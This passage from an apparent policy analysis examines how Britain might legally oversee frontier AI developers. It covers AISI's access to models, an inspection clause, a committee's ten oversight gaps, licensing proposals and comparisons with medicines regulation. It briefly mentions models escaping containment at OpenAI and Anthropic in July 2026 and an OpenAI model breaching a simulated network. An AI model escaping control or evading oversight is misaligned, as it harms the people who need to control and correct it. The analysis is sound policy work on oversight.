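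The argument for an agreement is that it would bind the countries where the developers are. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) says Britain needs both the United States and China on board. That could take a long time. Negotiations over European takeover rules ran from the 1980s until 2004, even though the countries involved already made laws together. Even with an agreement, Britain would still have to decide on legal powers, because someone would have to make reluctant developers let the experts in. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that Burnham has kept open the option of bringing in protections before the talks finish.

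Reynolds was more definite a week later. *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he warned in a BBC interview that Britain might lose access to frontier models if it took a legal step. He thought having rules and nobody to regulate was as bad as having all the players and no rules. Constantin also cites a *Guardian* report that officials fear a new regulator could end AISI's early access to American models. British businesses might be unable to buy a model, or British testers might be unable to see it before everyone else does, and a law could cause either loss without the other.

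### A power to inspect after an incident

The government has meanwhile asked Parliament for a power over AI companies in another bill, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. An amendment tabled on 19 October would help the government find out how cyber incidents involving AI happen and prevent more of them, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Secondary legislation would set the detailed rules after consultation with the industry.

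Smith (2026) gives a more dramatic account in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, saying that a new clause in the same bill would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their platforms anywhere in the world. The two accounts probably describe the same clause, and both could be right if ministers have drafted a broad power for a narrow purpose. In that case, secondary legislation will determine how much of the power officials can use.

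If Smith is right about the clause's breadth, it would give Britain its first power to require information from frontier developers. It would probably not replace testing before release, because the government describes its purpose as investigating incidents. It could still have helped after the escapes that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026. The clause is also in tension with Reynolds's argument. If a British law on foreign developers risks driving their products away, a power to inspect them after an incident carries some of that risk too.

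### Ten gaps

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's report, published on 18 November, identified ten gaps in Britain's oversight of AI, which extend well beyond testing. Britain has not defined which risks from AI are acceptable. It has no statutory power to obtain models, no independent check on companies' safety claims and no requirement for evidence of safety before release. It also cannot control how companies use and contain models internally, require them to report incidents, or halt a deployment. The committee also found weak safeguards for irreversible releases, poor routes to compensation and too little protection for whistleblowers.

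Parliament could close the gaps in incident reporting and whistleblower protection first, even if the science of testing is still immature, because neither requires the government to define an unacceptable risk or judge whether a model is safe. A power to halt deployment is hard to use fairly without that definition, since a developer could reasonably ask what standard its model had failed.

The committee suggests combining specific rules for known risks with a general duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights for the public, criminal penalties for misuse, and an international convention, because it does not expect one law to be enough. A general duty would help in a fast-moving industry because Parliament would not have to foresee each danger. But it would leave developers unsure what they had to do until a regulator or court told them.

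Most of these measures imply a statutory regulator, because somebody has to use the powers. The committee says that AISI "is not a regulator" and that its voluntary cooperation with developers and its access to talent need protecting. A law that closed the gap on model access could damage that cooperation if developers responded by giving AISI only what the law required.

### Should the tester be the regulator?

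The Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation founded by the former prime minister, produced *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) with people from industry, universities and civil society. The paper recommended that AISI become independent by statute, so that it could keep working closely with developers under limited political control. AISI would develop ways to evaluate models, promote international standards and support outside assessors, but another body would enforce the rules. The paper argued that becoming a regulator would undermine developers' trust in AISI.

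The paper offered the National Data Guardian as a model. The Guardian has statutory independence from the health department and issues guidance, while the Information Commissioner's Office holds the regulatory powers. The paper also cited the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation as a warning, judging it less effective because it never became independent as planned. The warning is somewhat relevant to AISI, since no statute yet stops a minister from moving or merging it.

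The paper proposed binding duties on well-resourced developers to manage risks and report on them. Expert bodies would settle details such as model access, so that Parliament would not have to amend an Act whenever the technology changed. It suggested that a new regulator might eventually be needed, or that ministers might hold powers in the meantime. Its lack of urgency rested partly on a judgement that the models of 2024 posed limited risks to national security. That judgement is now out of date, because by December 2026 AISI had seen an OpenAI model break into its hardest simulated company network on every run.

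The campaign group ControlAI wants AISI to become the regulator. Its paper *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes three licences. Developers would need the first to train a model with more than 10^25 computing operations, and would have to show how they would manage the risks and shut down a dangerous system. Large data centres and cloud providers would need the second, so that they kept track of their hardware and customers. Businesses building applications on a licensed model would need the third, which they would receive automatically if they did not significantly increase the model's capabilities. A board would set the thresholds and could order the shutdown of a model.

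The data centre licence would cover many centres too slow to train a frontier model on their own in any useful time. It would apply above 10^17 operations a second, and a centre running at exactly that speed would need 10^8 seconds, or just over three years, to perform 10^25 operations. ControlAI would also ban AI systems from improving or developing other AI systems. AISI told Burnham in November that AI companies were already using AI to build their next models, so the ban would outlaw current practice at leading developers. Most of these developers train their models outside Britain, where a British training licence would have no direct effect.

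The Ada Lovelace Institute also favours powers, both to compel access and to block a release.

Keeping AISI separate from the regulator protects its relationships with developers less than the Tony Blair Institute's paper suggests. The paper also proposed that AISI share relevant information with regulators, partly to help them hold developers to their safety commitments. A developer's engineer who knew this would be about as careful with AISI as with the regulator. The officials quoted in the *Guardian* seem to think similarly, since they feared that AISI could lose its early access if a new regulator were created.

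A partial barrier might work better, letting AISI pass on its findings about a dangerous model while keeping an engineer's informal remarks out of any case for a fine. It would still need exceptions for emergencies, as the fertility law showed when it stopped clinics from warning other doctors.

British experience also gives less reason to fear a combined body than the paper assumed. The Takeover Panel combines legal powers with informal advice, and bankers still consult it. But they need its goodwill for their next deal. AISI has the same leverage over developers only if they value its tests or depend on Britain for something else.

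### How far does the comparison with medicines go?

Blaise Metreweli, the head of the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6), supported the case for compulsory testing in a speech at the Doha Forum on 5 December. She called for developers to give independent researchers access to advanced models before commercial release, and compared this with safety assessment in aviation and medicines. Business Quarter reports that she contrasted AISI's £80 million with annual worldwide spending on AI of more than £2 trillion, which is over 25,000 times as much.

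Medicines regulation only partly supports her proposal. British drug reviewers read the companies' own results and did no tests themselves. The closest equivalent for AI would be a duty on developers to submit evidence of safety before release, which the committee lists separately from access to the model. This would need fewer government testers, but AISI would depend on experiments the developer had designed. AISI would also find it harder than drug reviewers did to know what evidence to ask for, because a general-purpose model may have thousands of uses rather than the stated use a drug has.

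The industries differ in other ways, which affect some powers more than others.

Parliament could regulate AI developers based abroad by licensing their products, as the Medicines Act did with drug companies, most of which were also foreign-owned. A drug company could avoid the Act only by giving up British sales. According to Constantin, Byrne told Reynolds in reply that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. The EU already has a law of this kind, and the main American developers have stayed in its market. But the EU has more than six times as many people as Britain, so a developer might accept terms there that it would refuse in Britain. Drug companies also had laboratories and factories in Britain and valued the NHS as a customer, which gave them further reason to stay.

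On balance, this difference weakens the case for powers, although Reynolds's version of the argument is too broad. Giving AISI three weeks with a model burdens a developer far less than being unable to sell it, so a modest access duty is unlikely to drive many companies away by itself. The larger difficulty, which drug companies did not face, is that another government may forbid the access, as the 17 days without new models showed.

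Drug reviewers dealt with dozens of manufacturers and hundreds of applications a year, whereas AISI tested a little over 30 models in about two years, mostly from a handful of developers. A law could therefore apply to very few companies, as the Tony Blair Institute's paper recommended, and AISI could know each of them well. Voluntary agreements are easier to negotiate with so few companies, but each refusal is more serious. If one of four leading developers refuses, officials may know nothing about a quarter of the most capable models.

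This strengthens the case for a power to obtain access. But it weakens the case for a licence, because refusing one to a leading developer would take away a product that many British businesses already rely on. Ministers and the developer would both know that one refusal could affect several industries at once, since these businesses mostly use AI through software subscriptions and cloud services.

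OpenAI and Anthropic released five models in the first 22 days of September 2026, and a newer version of GPT-6 Astra followed within three months. By the late 1970s, the marketing review for a new drug took more than eight months on average. A review that slow would often approve an AI model after its replacement had arrived. AISI's deepest tests take several weeks, which is already a long time given how often new versions appear.

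Frequent updates therefore favour a continuing right of access over licensing each version, since a test of September's model may be of little use in judging December's. ControlAI's automatic approval for minor changes would reduce the burden, but it covers applications built on a model, and somebody would still have to establish that a change was minor. Developers do not always know in advance what a new version can do. A regulator could instead require notice of every update and choose which ones to test, much as inspectors choose which factories to visit.

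A frontier model can do harm before it has any customers, because its developer may already be using it to write software, run experiments or help train its successor. A drug harms nobody while it stays in the laboratory, and the law required a company to get permission before giving it to patients in a trial. In its letter to Burnham, AISI said it believed, with great uncertainty, that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. The test Metreweli proposed, just before commercial release, could come months after the riskiest period began.

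Companies' internal use of unreleased models is a strong reason to give the institute legal powers, but those powers would be hard to apply to it. Voluntary disclosure has clear limits. Byrne complained to Burnham that Anthropic had redacted a lot of the evidence in an outside evaluator's recent work. A power to demand information would let officials read such evidence even if the public could not. But most internal use happens in the United States and involves no British sale to which Parliament could attach a condition. The main exception is Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London. Parliament could require any company selling AI in Britain to report on its unreleased models too, but a company might well see that as much more intrusive than a test of the product it sells.

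Testing before release matters more for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run, than it does for drugs. Officials could halt sales of a drug such as Opren by suspending its licence, but neither the developer nor a regulator can withdraw copies of a model that people have already downloaded, so there may be no useful action to take after release.

The committee notes that Chinese developers are releasing increasing numbers of these models, which are cheap and easy to adopt. Metreweli's recommendations extend to them. A British law could make a British developer wait for a test, but it would have very little effect on a company in Hangzhou that publishes a model on an American website. Open weights therefore strengthen the case for checks before release, but make it less reasonable to expect Britain to impose them alone. Narayan similarly said that openly distributed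 models make it impossible to be "an isolated island".

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, AISI can test the model for as long as it likes, remove its safeguards and train it further without asking anyone's permission. A legal power of access would therefore be useful only in the weeks before publication.

### An American model under three laws

Suppose an American developer plans to offer a new model in Britain on 1 June, through its own website and a cloud provider. It has worldwide sales of £20 billion a year, of which £600 million (3%) comes from Britain. The table shows what the company would have to do under three possible British laws, each of which includes the duties in the column before it.

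| | Duty to notify | Duty to give access | Licence before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company must do | Tell AISI about the model by 1 May | Give AISI a version without safeguards for three weeks in May | Wait for a regulator's decision before offering the model in Britain |
| What it may lawfully refuse | Any test of the model | Any change to the model or the launch date | Nothing that the regulator makes a condition of the licence |
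| What Britain can do if the company breaks the law | Fine it | Fine it, or ask a court to order access | Fine it, and order British cloud providers and app stores to stop offering the model |
| What Britain can do about a dangerous model | Ask for a test and warn the public if the company refuses | Warn the company, other public bodies and the public | Refuse the licence or attach conditions |

Under the duty to notify, AISI learns on 1 May that the model exists. It asks for a version without safeguards, and the company lawfully declines because its engineers are busy. AISI can publish the refusal, which today would risk the relationship that its other access depends on. Government departments can decide not to buy the model. AISI can also start testing the public version on 1 June, but by then the public is already exposed to any danger it finds. The duty would be most useful for detecting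 a new developer that AISI had not been watching.

The duty to give access changes what AISI knows in May. Suppose that in the second week its testers find that the model, with its filters off, can break into a water company's control systems. The developer replies that its filters block such requests and launches on 1 June as planned, without breaking the law. AISI can warn the National Cyber Security Centre, which can tell water companies what to fix before the launch. A written warning might also count against the developer if somebody later sued it over an attack, which gives it a reason to take the finding seriously.

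If the company refused access altogether, it could be fined up to £600 million if Britain adopted the EU's maximum of 3% of worldwide sales. That is everything the company earns in Britain in a year. The threat of such a large fine would almost certainly make the company comply if it could. But if its own government had forbidden it to comply, it would do better to stop selling the model in Britain than to risk the fine. Collecting the fine would also be difficult if the company kept few assets in Britain.

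Under a licence, the regulator could respond to the water company finding by allowing the launch only if the filters stayed on for British users. The developer would probably accept. If the new model raised its British sales by a tenth, or £60 million a year, a six-week delay would cost it about £7 million, a small sum for a company of its size. It might worry more that other countries would copy the British licence and impose delays of their own.

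Refusing the licence would protect Britain much less than refusing one for a drug. A drug harms the people who take it, so keeping it out of British pharmacies protects British patients. The AI company could still launch in America on 1 June, and a criminal in another country could use the model against a British water company whose engineers were not allowed to use it for defence. This is the best argument for Reynolds's position, but it applies more to cyberattacks than to harms from British people using the product, such as a chatbot giving them dangerous medical advice.

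Suppose that in mid-May the White House asks the company not to share the model with British testers. The duty to notify would probably cause little trouble, since AISI has already received the notice. An access duty would need a rule for this. If it excuses companies whose own government forbids access, Washington can in effect suspend the British law whenever it likes. If it does not, the company has to disobey one government or keep the model out of Britain. Under a licence, the model stays off the British market until somebody gives way. That might help British ministers in negotiations, because an American company would be losing sales. But the American government has already made British medicine prices part of a trade deal and could do the same with AI.

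None of these laws would have applied to Claude Mythos 5.1 at its launch in September 2026, because Anthropic supplied it only to organisations in the United States. To cover such a model, Parliament would have to require any company that sells an AI product in Britain to submit all its frontier models, including those no British customer can buy.
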